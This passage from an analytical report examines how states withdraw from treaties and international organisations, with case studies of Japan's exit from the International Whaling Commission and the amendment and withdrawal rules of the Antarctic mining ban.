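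Withdrawals also cluster when international politics shifts. Axis powers and other states left the League of Nations and the ILO in the years before and during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union and its allies left several global organisations between 1949 and 1952. The withdrawals from the landmine ban that several of Russia's neighbours announced in 2025 look like another cluster. A shared threat or a new alliance can lead many states to leave at once, so it is misleading to treat each member's risk of leaving as independent.

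A painful exit can have the opposite effect. Support for European integration rose in other member states as they watched Britain's long departure from the European Union, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*

States threaten to leave far more often than they leave, and by some calculations they do not carry out about 90% of their threats. Tverskoi found a smaller gap in 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022, with more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits, though some exits may have come without a threat. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal largely as a last attempt to bargain for change. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have drifted from those of other members, and when their power is declining and they expect to have less leverage later.

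### Whether the organisation survives

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 international organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, unless a successor organisation replaced it. They used survival models, which estimate how an event changes the risk of death in a given year, and controlled for factors such as region, purpose and size.

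Withdrawals in general had no clear effect on that risk, and only 7% of the deaths came after any withdrawal. Neither the number nor the share of departing members had a clear effect, although in an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a larger share of departures raised the risk. That result evidently depends on the details of the analysis.

The departure of a founding member was more dangerous. It multiplied the estimated risk of the organization ending the following year by about five, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 20. Some departures were probably symptoms rather than causes. Founding members left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, for example, but the end of the Cold War caused both.

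The departure of an economically powerful state seemed to protect an organisation, which is harder to believe. The model's estimated risk of death in the following year is practically zero, probably only because no organisation in the sample happened to die in the year after such a departure. Over longer periods, five of the 51 organisations that a powerful state had left did die.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the survival of the others to reform and to the return of departing states. When the United States left UNIDO in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut its staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany then decided to stay. The United States never rejoined, but it did return to six of the twelve organisations it had left between 1919 and 2011. Across all countries, the departing state returned in 40% of cases in this study and about half in their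 2026 analysis. Organisations did better when the departing state returned, but this is partly because a state can only return to an organisation that still exists.

An organisation that gives advice or pays for projects can carry on with fewer members, while a limit on weapons may be worthless once a major military power has left. Commodity organisations are a closer parallel, because they try to control a market and need the main producers to take part. Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. The association lost other important members and much of its funding, and its remaining members dissolved it. Security organisations also ended somewhat sooner than economic ones in the survival models, but the difference was only weakly significant.

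### What leaving costs

After a state leaves a treaty, others may be less willing to make new agreements with it. To measure this, Schmidt counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other states joined each year, for each of the 222 first exits. He compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it, before and after the exit. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally.

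Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties than the comparison group. The average treaty had about 25 members, which together would have made about 368 ratifications in that time without the exit. The estimate implies that they made 29 fewer, or 339, a drop of roughly one per member. When Schmidt reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, he found no comparable drop, which makes it less likely that relations were already deteriorating before the exits.

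The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. There were only nine exits from security treaties, so Schmidt had to analyse them together with the economic ones. How much a state loses by leaving an arms control treaty in particular therefore remains unknown.

Schmidt reports that states outside the treaty did not change their behaviour significantly. This is some evidence against the idea that leaving damages a state's reputation generally. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, argue that it does, because markets and other governments may trust the state less. Both could be right if the wider damage appears in something other than treaty ratifications.

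A second study, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt 2024), found that after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members reform that treaty more often but reform similar treaties with comparable memberships less often. The second effect is larger.

These costs are modest. A government that believes a treaty endangers its security is unlikely to stay in it just to avoid losing a few dozen ratifications over seven years. The costs could matter more to a government that sees only a small advantage in leaving.

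A government may also lose votes by leaving. In a survey just before the 2020 US presidential election, 65% of respondents preferred to remain in international organisations even if these sometimes fell short, while 35% leaned towards leaving. Republicans were more likely to choose a hypothetical candidate who favoured withdrawal, while Democrats and independents were less likely to. In related experiments, support for leaving rose when the question described leaving as serving US national interests. The examples included NATO and the World Trade Organization, so opinion on a weapons ban could be quite different.

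### The US withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. By February 2025, he had ordered a review of US memberships (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). No earlier government had announced so many departures at once, and the number seems to make earlier withdrawal rates obsolete.

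But most of the 66 would not have counted as withdrawals in the older data. The United States belongs to about 90 formal international organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of these on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other bodies outside the UN were forums, coalitions, funds or programmes. The list also included the United Nations University, which has no member states, so the United States could not leave it.

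Leaving even a handful of organisations is a lot by historical standards. The four formal organisations that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name are about as many as all countries together left in an average year between 1914 and 2022, and a third as many as the United States had left between 1919 and 2011. The choice of which organisations to leave was more typical. The United States stayed in the UN itself and the World Bank, where it has great influence, and mostly chose to leave smaller bodies where it has less.

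## The commercial whaling moratorium and Japan's departure

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium. The International Whaling Commission, which then had 14 members, preferred to keep regulating one species and stock at a time. But in 1982 it voted to end all commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season.

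Many of the governments that voted for the commercial whaling moratorium called it temporary, and the International Whaling Commission committed to reviewing it by 1990. The moratorium is still in force forty years after it took effect, and Japan, which tried hardest to lift it, has left the Commission.

### Zero until further notice

The moratorium is paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule to the whaling convention. It sets the commercial catch limit for every whale stock at zero for the 1986 coastal season, the 1985/86 high-seas season, "and thereafter". The Commission must keep this under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it was to assess how the ban had affected the stocks and "consider modification" of the paragraph, including limits above zero (text quoted in Morishita, 2013, *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*).

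This review clause sets a date but no condition. The members had to consider a change but didn't have to make one, and the paragraph doesn't specify how many whales would be enough to justify one. Nothing happens if the date passes. If the drafters had left out "and thereafter", the zero limits would have applied to one season, and their supporters would have needed a new majority to keep them.

That majority is three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, and abstentions do not count. If all 89 current members vote yes or no, 67 must agree to change the paragraph and 23 can block a change. This threshold has protected the moratorium since its adoption in 1982, but it also nearly prevented that adoption. The vote was 25 for and 7 against, with 5 abstentions, so the moratorium passed with one vote more than the 24 it needed.

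The threshold also stops the moratorium's supporters from adding protections. Brazil and its neighbours have been proposing a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since 1998. In 2024, 40 members voted for it and 14 against, leaving it one vote short of the 41 it needed. Each camp has enough votes to block changes to the rules but not enough to pass its own.

### Why the review never lifted it

The Commission's Scientific Committee did the work the moratorium asked for, spending more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catch limits. The procedure calculates a limit for each stock from estimates of its size and records of past catches. It leaves wide margins in case those records are badly wrong or an environmental disaster kills many of the whales. Doug Butterworth, a fisheries scientist on the committee, said that almost all the world's fisheries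 would have to close if they had to meet the same standard. The procedure would still have allowed some hunting of abundant species such as the minke, a small baleen whale.

The committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure in 1993, but the Commission did not adopt it. The committee's British chair, Philip Hammond, resigned. In a letter that Morishita reprints, Hammond wrote that the Commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science" and asked what the point of having a scientific committee was.

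The Commission accepted the procedure a year later but did not use it. It first wanted a system of inspectors and observers, the Revised Management Scheme, to make sure whalers kept to the limits. This was reasonable, since Russian scientists had just revealed that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 more whales than the Soviet Union had reported.

The negotiations lasted from 1994 to 2006. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members disagreed about how many observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, whether to keep DNA records of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package under which paragraph 10(e) would become invalid on a set date and members could hunt only in their national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years.

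Some governments thought this a good basis for further work. Others objected to several parts of it, including any link between adopting the inspection scheme and lifting the moratorium, though a scheme for inspecting commercial whaling has little use while commercial whaling is banned. In 2005 Japan forced a vote on its own version, which would have lifted the moratorium. It needed 39 votes and received 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. The talks stopped the following year.

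Each side blamed the other for the failure to reach a deal. Morishita, who represented Japan in many of the negotiations, writes that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents added a new one. The opponents replied that the whaling countries had resisted international observers and refused to pay for enforcement. Both accounts may be accurate. A government that opposed whaling in principle had reason to avoid a deal, because without one the catch limit stayed at zero.

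The membership had also changed. Any government can join by notifying the United States, even if it has never hunted whales, and most of the current 89 members have no whaling industry. Opponents of whaling benefited from this in the years before 1982, and supporters benefited later. Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* recorded a 33 to 32 vote in 2006 for a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". The declaration had no legal force. Changing the Schedule would have required 49 of the 65 votes cast, so even at their strongest the supporters were 16 votes short.

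In 2010, the Commission's chair and vice-chair made the last serious attempt at a compromise, proposing a ten-year interim arrangement that would have left paragraph 10(e) in place. Japan, Norway and Iceland would have cut their catches substantially, and in return the Commission would have accepted and supervised the remaining whaling. The International Whaling Commission (2010) recorded that catch limits and international trade had been especially hard to settle. Japan said a main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic hunt.

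Morishita argues that governments that wanted fewer dead whales should have accepted the compromise. In his view, campaign groups needed the conflict to raise money, while politicians in countries like Australia risked nothing by opposing whaling and would have suffered politically for compromising. Morishita has a stake in the dispute, but the incentives he describes are plausible. The refusal also looks better in hindsight, because Japan gave up the Antarctic hunt nine years later without getting the Commission's approval for whaling in return.

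Meanwhile, a form of lock-in developed as other rules reinforced the moratorium or came to depend on it. In 1994 the Commission made the Southern Ocean a sanctuary and banned commercial whaling there regardless of the state of the stocks, so lifting paragraph 10(e) alone would no longer reopen the Antarctic. In 2000 Japan asked the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species to relax its controls on certain minke stocks. That convention's secretariat found that the stocks did not meet the biological criteria for the strictest listing, but still advised against the change because the whaling moratorium was in force.

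The Commission has also written a rule with the opposite default. Indigenous communities in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere hunt whales under separate limits that the moratorium does not cover. Renewing these limits used to require repeated and bitter votes. Since 2018, they renew automatically for six years if scientists find no harm to the stocks, the hunters do not ask for a higher limit, and governments submit their information on time. The first renewal, in 2024, went through without a vote. Paragraph 10(e) has no such mechanism, so members must still argue over whether to lift the moratorium after a favourable scientific finding.

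### Was the bargain broken?

Japan's case begins with the 1946 convention, whose stated purpose was to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Morishita collected statements that the moratorium's supporters made to the Commission before it was adopted. In 1974 the United States asked for a ten-year moratorium, citing poor data. In 1979 Sweden was willing to discuss resuming whaling once the science had improved. Britain said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain described the 1982 proposal as a temporary interruption.

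Better data later became available, and by the time Morishita wrote, the Commission's own website put the number of Antarctic minke whales at several hundred thousand. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) argued that members opposed to all commercial whaling had ignored one of the convention's two purposes and had never properly considered changing the moratorium, though legally obliged to consider this by 1990.

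Much of this is persuasive as history. It is weaker as law, because an obligation to "consider" something requires little, and governments that sat through twelve years of talks can say they met it. Also, not every supporter made the pause depend on whale numbers alone. In both 1979 and 1981, Britain also wanted better killing methods before whaling could resume.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) argues for keeping the catch limit at zero. Some populations are recovering, but others remain badly depleted, and the proposal argues that hunting would add to the pressures whales now face from fishing gear, ship strikes, noise and pollution. This is a good reason not to hunt depleted stocks, but it is less convincing for abundant ones, since the catch-limit procedure works stock by stock and would presumably keep the limit for depleted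 stocks at zero.

Compliance is a better argument. Japan, Norway and Iceland say their methods for setting catch limits resemble those of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), but the IWC has not set or endorsed any of their limits, and the European Commission considers the IWC's procedure more cautious than theirs. Proper supervision would also be expensive, and in 2024 a group of campaign organisations complained that the governments asking for whaling to resume were unwilling to pay for it.

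Many opponents of whaling also think that killing whales is cruel or wrong in itself, and no survey of whale numbers could change their minds. The convention does not mention this objection, but governments can still base their votes on it. The Commission's own account of the 1982 decision lists both scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the causes.

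Some governments voted for the moratorium in 1982 as a pause, while others hoped it would be permanent. This difference probably explains why the ban lasted better than any later bad faith does. The promise to review the ban by 1990 suited both groups because neither had to settle what evidence would end it. When the evidence came in, those who wanted a permanent ban needed only slightly more than a quarter of the votes to keep it.

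### Ways round the ban

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union used the objection procedure, which exempts a member from a new decision if it objects in time. Norway's objection still stands. According to EIA, an environmental campaign group, Norwegians killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before the moratorium. Norway at first hunted under scientific permits, then resumed commercial whaling in 1993 with a catch of 157. The Commission repeatedly asked it to stop. In *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), the members complained that Norway had raised its quota again despite three earlier requests.

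The requests had no legal force, and Norway suffered little for ignoring them. In 2014 it killed 736 minke whales. The Local puts Japan's catch that year at 196 and quotes a campaigner who complained that nobody took diplomatic measures against Norway.

Japan had also objected, but the United States pressured it to withdraw its objection by threatening its fishing rights in American waters. A 1979 law required the US government to cut a country's rights there by at least half if it found that the country was undermining the whaling convention. Japanese fleets caught far more fish off Alaska than whales anywhere. In 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would withdraw its objection and stop commercial whaling by 1988, and that the United States would not impose the penalty. Conservation groups sued to force the penalty anyway, but the US Supreme Court narrowly upheld the deal in 1986.

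This is the clearest success of outside pressure in the moratorium's history, but the pressure could not last because the United States was giving the Alaskan fishery to its own fleet. When the United States finally cut off Japan's fishing rights in 1988, over a new whale hunt for research, Japan had almost none left.

Iceland did not object in 1982, so the moratorium bound it, and it left the Commission in 1992. It later asked to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). The members refused, and at their 2002 meeting in Shimonoseki they upheld the refusal by 25 votes to 20, as Just Food reported. Iceland rejoined later that year with the reservation. Several governments protested. Mexico declared that it would not regard Iceland as a party to the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

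Iceland left the whaling convention and rejoined with the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982. Negotiators who want an objection procedure to close after 90 days therefore also need a rule about returning members, which the whaling convention lacks.

### Scientific permits and the 2014 judgment

After giving up its objection to the moratorium in a deal with the United States, Japan turned to the research permits that Article VIII allows. It began hunting under them in the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season and sold the meat. Critics regarded this as commercial whaling under another name. The Commission could criticise the permits but not refuse them.

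In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. In March 2014 the court ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as whaling for purposes of scientific research. The judges accepted that the programme involved some science, but found that Japan had not justified killing so many whales for it. The hunt therefore breached the moratorium, and the court ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits.

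Japan obeyed the ruling, and its fleet killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In 2015 it announced a new research programme there, with an annual quota of 333 minke whales. That year it also changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, so that other states could no longer sue it over living marine resources.

The ruling gave other members a legal test to apply. In a 2014 resolution, they asked the Scientific Committee to check whether researchers could use non-lethal methods and whether the sample was larger than the research needed. In 2016 they declared that future permits would need the Commission's approval. The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* pointed out that the Commission has no power to enforce this. The judgment reduced the Antarctic hunt without ending it.

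### Japan leaves

In September 2018, at the Commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan made a last proposal for a new committee on sustainable whaling, catch limits for abundant stocks, and a way to pass some changes to the Schedule by simple majority. The members rejected it 41 to 27 and also adopted a declaration reaffirming the moratorium.

On 26 December Japan announced that it would leave. Under the convention, a member can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January, so Japan acted less than a week before the deadline and was out six months later. In its statement, the ministry complained that the September meeting had shown that members with different views could not even coexist. Japan would hunt commercially in its territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. It would stop killing whales in the Antarctic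 and the rest of the Southern Hemisphere.

The ministry did not explain why it was giving up the Antarctic hunt, but the law was probably a major reason. Only members of the convention can issue scientific permits, so Japan lost its legal cover for whaling there when it left. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea also obliges states to cooperate on conserving whales through international organisations. A modest hunt near home is easier to reconcile with that duty than a factory fleet in the Antarctic. Japan still attends the Commission's meetings as an observer.

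Japan resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019, the day after its exit took effect. Its breakout time was close to zero, even after thirty years without commercial whaling, because research hunts had kept its ships and crews at work. This suggests that the moratorium had created little lock-in.

In the last years before it left, Japan was killing about 640 whales a year under research permits, more than half of them in the Antarctic. Its quota for the second half of 2019 was 227. In July 2024 the fisheries agency expanded the hunt by adding 59 fin whales, the second-largest species of whale, which Japan had not hunted since 2011. *Widerstand gegen kommerziellen Walfang*, by the animal welfare group IFAW, lists annual quotas totaling 413 whales: 187 Bryde's, 142 minke, 59 fin and 25 sei. That total is still about a third lower than the number Japan killed each year before it left.

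Japan's departure removed a layer of scrutiny. At the Commission's 2024 meeting, Britain pointed out that the last assessment of North Pacific fin whales dated from 1975, and the Scientific Committee replied that a new one was not among its priorities. Japan says it calculates its catch limits with the Commission's method, but in February 2025 the Commission's bureau noted that the Scientific Committee disagreed with Japan's assertions about this.

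Weak demand has probably restrained the hunt more than any rule. The Japanese ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s, and now eat only 1,000 to 2,000, according to IFAW. The government budgeted about 5.1 billion yen, or some $47 million, to support whaling in 2019. An industry this weak was unlikely to send fleets back around the world once the legal barrier was gone. If whaling had still been very profitable, Japan might have left decades earlier and planned a much larger hunt.

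No other member followed Japan in leaving, although the convention would have let them leave on the same day. Norway and Iceland had no reason to, since they could already hunt as members. Governments that sided with Japan but did not hunt would have lost their votes and gained nothing. The Commission had 88 members in 2024 and 89 in 2026.

This history is close to what Barrett's theory predicts. The states that wanted to hunt whales opted out or left, and the others carried on without them. The exception is the period when the United States could threaten Japan's fishing industry, but Barrett's theory allows for such penalties.

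Japan's exit also made the moratorium harder to lift, because it removed a vote for lifting it and the most powerful advocate of doing so. When the governments that most dislike a restriction leave, the remaining members on average support it more strongly, and a proposal to lift it is less likely to pass.

### The meetings in Lima and Hobart

The leading advocate in the Commission for lifting the moratorium is now Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state that has never hunted whales commercially. In Lima in September 2024, it proposed a resolution to that end, then withdrew it for lack of agreement. Members instead voted 37 to 12, with 8 abstentions, for a European resolution supporting the moratorium. Some opponents were absent because several delegations from developing countries had trouble getting visas for Peru, but even a few dozen more votes would have left them far short of the three-quarters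 majority needed to lift the ban.

Antigua and Barbuda tried again in July 2026 with a milder title. *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*, an account by the campaign group OceanCare, describes the central proposal as a task force on reviving the procedure for setting commercial catch limits. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. OceanCare links Antigua and Barbuda's position to Japanese aid, which the country's commissioner, Daven Joseph, put at more than $200 million over two decades. Joseph saw nothing wrong with this. In a poll for a local conservation trust, 64% of the country's residents opposed commercial whaling.

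The Commission met in Hobart, Australia, at the end of September. Kessler (2026) reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day, 2 October. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again. Passing the resolution would not have lifted the moratorium, because resolutions need only a simple majority and do not bind members. By 2026 the moratorium's opponents could not get the Commission to begin a process that might lead to a vote on lifting it, and they would almost certainly have lost such a vote.

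Iceland may end its commercial whaling. Its whalers killed two fin whales in June 2026, the first since 2023, and could take up to 150 over the summer, according to IFAW's *Erster Finnwal getötet* (2026). But the government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban the hunt. A ban would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries still whaling commercially, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

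### What it did for whales

Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). That total is high for a moratorium, but whalers in the 1960s killed as many in about eight months. The average since 1986 is a little under 1,200 a year.

The moratorium accounts for only part of the difference. Catches had already fallen a long way by 1982, partly because fewer whales were left to catch, and the Commission had banned hunting blue and humpback whales in the 1960s. Humpbacks are the best-known success, with numbers growing by about 10% a year in some areas, fast enough to double in a little over seven years. The Queenslander's *'Not all good news' amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) reports some 50,000 of them on their annual journey to Antarctic feeding grounds. Much of that recovery would probably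 have happened under the older ban, as long as whalers obeyed it.

The moratorium had its greatest direct effect on the species that whalers were still hunting in the early 1980s, above all the minke, which was also the most abundant. EIA credits it with preventing the extinction of several great whale species, but this is hard to establish for species that earlier rules already protected. Still, a zero catch limit is easier to police than dozens of separate limits, and the Soviet record shows how badly the older rules could fail. The ban may also have helped shrink the industry until few people wanted it back, although falling demand would have shrunk it somewhat anyway.

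Some whales have not recovered at all. Antarctic blue whale numbers were still low when Morishita wrote in 2013. The large species that the Commission then considered in danger of extinction were the North Atlantic and North Pacific right whales. Ships and fishing gear now kill North Atlantic right whales, and catch limits cannot prevent these deaths.

Kämmerer (2026) points out in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* that the moratorium also leaves out dolphins and most small whales. At Hobart, Switzerland proposed a resolution on the deliberate hunting of these animals but withdrew it on the third day. The Commission's first extinction alert concerned the vaquita, a small porpoise that fishing nets have nearly wiped out.

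## The ban on mining in Antarctica

Unlike the whaling moratorium, the ban on mining in Antarctica forbids an industry that has never existed there. Governments at first planned to allow mining under strict conditions, but in 1991 they adopted a ban instead. The ban has no end date, but it has a review clause that opens in 2048. Because the United States insisted, it also gives countries a right to leave if the parties agree to change the ban but the change then stalls.

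### From a permit system to a ban

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peace and science. It has 58 parties, but only 29 of them, the Consultative Parties, make decisions. The twelve original signatories have this status automatically, and other states can gain it by doing substantial research in Antarctica.

In Wellington in June 1988, the Consultative Parties adopted a convention to regulate mining. According to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the convention provided a way of deciding whether to allow mining, without presuming that any would ever take place. Opening any area to exploration would have required a unanimous vote of 20 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Antarctic as a Park*, and production would have had to wait for a further agreement on liability for environmental damage.

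Even so, environmental groups feared that the convention would make destructive mining look acceptable. On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign it and would seek a ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him that August. Australia claims about 42% of the continent, more than any other country, so a mining regime that it rejected was unlikely to succeed.

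The Consultative Parties negotiated the replacement, the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (the Madrid Protocol), in less than a year and adopted it on 4 October 1991. It entered into force on 14 January 1998, once all 26 states that had been Consultative Parties at its adoption had ratified it. Article 7 reads: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The protocol does not permit reservations, so no state can do what Iceland did with whaling and join while exempting itself from the ban.

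The ban changed less than it might seem, because the 1988 convention would also have barred mining unless every voting state agreed to open an area. But the convention would have given those states a procedure for approving mining, which under the protocol they would have to negotiate first.

### What it takes to change the ban

Article 25 of the protocol sets out two ways to amend it. The parties can use the first at any time, before or after 2048, but all 29 Consultative Parties must agree, so any one of them can block an attempt to lift the ban this way.

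From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the protocol entered into force, any Consultative Party may also request a conference to review how the protocol is working, and one request is enough for the conference to be held. The Strategist's *Undersea mining push could echo in Antarctica* reports that three-quarters of the Consultative Parties must agree to hold the conference, but the protocol contains no such condition.

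The conference can adopt an amendment only if a majority of all parties to the protocol support it, including at least 20 (three-quarters) of the 26 original Consultative Parties. Seven of those 26 can therefore block adoption.

An adopted amendment enters into force only after three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones. Up to six of the 26 could be outvoted at the conference, but any one of them could still stop the amendment by not ratifying it. The three-quarters requirement currently has no effect, because three-quarters of the 29 Consultative Parties is 22, fewer than the 26 original states that must ratify anyway. It would matter only if there were 35 or more Consultative Parties. Each of the three states admitted since 1991 can block a change that requires unanimity, but not one made through a review conference.

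The mining ban also cannot end until a binding legal regime is in force under which the parties can decide whether particular mining activities are acceptable, and on what terms. The regime must protect the interests of both the states with territorial claims and those that reject the claims. Any amendment to Article 7 must include this regime, so a conference cannot just delete the article.

If an amendment to the mining ban has not entered into force within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice that it is withdrawing from the protocol, and its obligations end two years later. The protocol has no other exit clause, so a state cannot withdraw just because 2048 has passed, a conference has met, or a proposal has failed to win enough votes.

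The walk-out right weakens the veto that each of the 26 has over ratification. Suppose 25 of them ratify a strict mining regime and one refuses. The amendment fails, but any of the 25 may then leave, and a state that leaves is bound by neither the ban nor the new regime. A government that opposes mining would have to choose between accepting regulated mining and risking unregulated mining. It would be safer to find six allies and defeat the amendment at the conference, because then nobody gains the right to leave.

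A state could also abuse the withdrawal clause by voting for an amendment, declining to ratify it, and then citing the resulting delay as its reason for leaving. Other governments would probably call this bad faith, but the clause does not limit withdrawal to states that have ratified the amendment.

### Why the United States wanted a way out

By the end of April 1991, the negotiators in Madrid had a draft that most governments supported. The chief US delegate, Curtis Bohlen, stressed that future generations could change the ban. "It is not a permanent ban," he told reporters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ANTARCTIC MINING BAN GAINS GROUND*.

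In June, the United States refused to sign. The other 25 voting members were ready to sign at a ceremony on the Antarctic Treaty's thirtieth anniversary, but the ceremony had to be postponed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. A British minister told Parliament that the dispute was about the procedure for amending the ban (Hansard (1991)). Sorensen (1991) wrote in *U.S. targets last wilderness*, which was sympathetic to the environmental campaigners, that the United States objected to giving each country a veto over mining and wanted any country to be able to withdraw on two years' notice.

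The final text was a compromise that kept the two years' notice but let a country withdraw only if an amendment had been adopted and had not entered into force within three years. On 3 July, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would sign, saying that the revised procedure protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991)).

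Bohlen presented this as a matter of principle, but US officials were also thinking about minerals. Daily Maverick's *Antarctica Day 2024* quotes a congressional committee as saying in 1992 that the United States would accept an indefinite ban but not a permanent one, in case it ever needed Antarctic minerals. The committee added that the United States had made the withdrawal clause a condition of signing. Bush (1992) also called the ban "indefinite" in *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Antarctic Treaty Protocol on Environmental Protection*.

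This supports Helfer's argument that a right to leave can attract states to a treaty. Without the clause, the United States might well have stayed out, and the protocol could not then have entered into force, because all 26 states had to ratify it. But the clause also made the ban less secure after 2048.

### The earliest date for leaving

Suppose a state requests a conference on the first possible day, and the conference adopts an amendment on 1 July 2048. This would be very fast, since the amendment must contain a complete mining regime.

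| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The protocol enters into force | 14 January 1998 |
| A Consultative Party may request a conference | 14 January 2048 |
| The conference adopts an amendment | 1 July 2048 |
| The right to give notice arises, if the amendment is still not in force | 1 July 2051 |
| A withdrawal notified at once takes effect | 1 July 2053 |

Even if the conference met and adopted the amendment on 14 January 2048, no state could use the clause to leave before 14 January 2053. Mining would start later still, because the state would need time to explore and build. Other governments would have five years' warning between the adoption of the amendment and the first departure, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

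Mining could lawfully begin before 2053 if all the necessary states ratified the amendment quickly, or if the Consultative Parties agreed unanimously to change the ban before 2048. But ratification is slow even when nobody objects. The same 26 states took more than six years to bring the protocol into force, and Australia, which had proposed the ban, took two and a half years to ratify it. At that pace, they would miss the three-year deadline for ratifying an amendment, and the right to leave would arise.

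These dates apply only to parties to the protocol. Some parties to the Antarctic Treaty have not joined it and so have not accepted the ban.

### The myth of 2048

The ban does not expire in 2048, although many people believe it does. It continues if nobody requests a conference, or if a conference meets and changes nothing. The mistake is common enough that the Consultative Parties adopted a resolution in 2023 committing themselves to "dispelling the myth" (Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, *ATCM XLV Final Report*).

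Some corrections overstate how secure the ban is. Daily Maverick objects to commentators who say that after 2048 only a consensus could lift it. Those commentators are nearly right about lifting the ban, since each of the 26 original states must ratify the change. But they overlook the walk-out right, which could let one state leave the ban while it stayed in force for everyone else.

### How much the ban's survival proves

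No party has withdrawn from the protocol, and according to CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, no country has ever taken action to mine there commercially. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because mining in Antarctica has probably never been worth the trouble.

Nobody has proved that any deposit in Antarctica could be mined at a profit. In 2020 a Russian company announced it had found more than 500 billion barrels of potential oil and gas in the Southern Ocean. That would be about 15 years of world oil consumption, but "potential" resources are estimates, and much of the oil in an actual field can be too expensive to extract. In 1979 a representative of Gulf Oil estimated that the most promising parts of the Ross and Weddell seas could hold about 50 billion barrels.

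The costs of mining in Antarctica would be enormous. The ice is up to five kilometres thick and moves, and transport in and out is hazardous, according to the educational website Discovering Antarctica. Ownership is also unsettled. Seven states claim territory, some of the claims overlap, and the Antarctic Treaty neither recognises nor denies them. Even without a ban, a company could not be sure whose licence would protect its investment.

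The Conversation's *In 30 years the Antarctic Treaty becomes modifiable* argues that China and the United States support the ban only because they can meet their energy needs elsewhere. Nobody can test this while Antarctic oil remains unprofitable, but fishing offers a rough comparison. Krill fishing in Antarctic waters is profitable, and governments have found it much harder to agree on restrictions there. In October 2026, the commission that manages Antarctic marine life ended its annual meeting without agreeing on new marine reserves or revised krill fishing rules (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). If mining Antarctic minerals were profitable too, the protocol might have a much worse record.

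Still, the ban mattered in 1991, because governments evidently thought that mining might become worthwhile. They had spent years negotiating rules for it, and the United States risked a diplomatic rupture to keep the option of mining. The ban may also have discouraged companies from exploring enough to find out whether mining would be worthwhile.

### Russia's surveys

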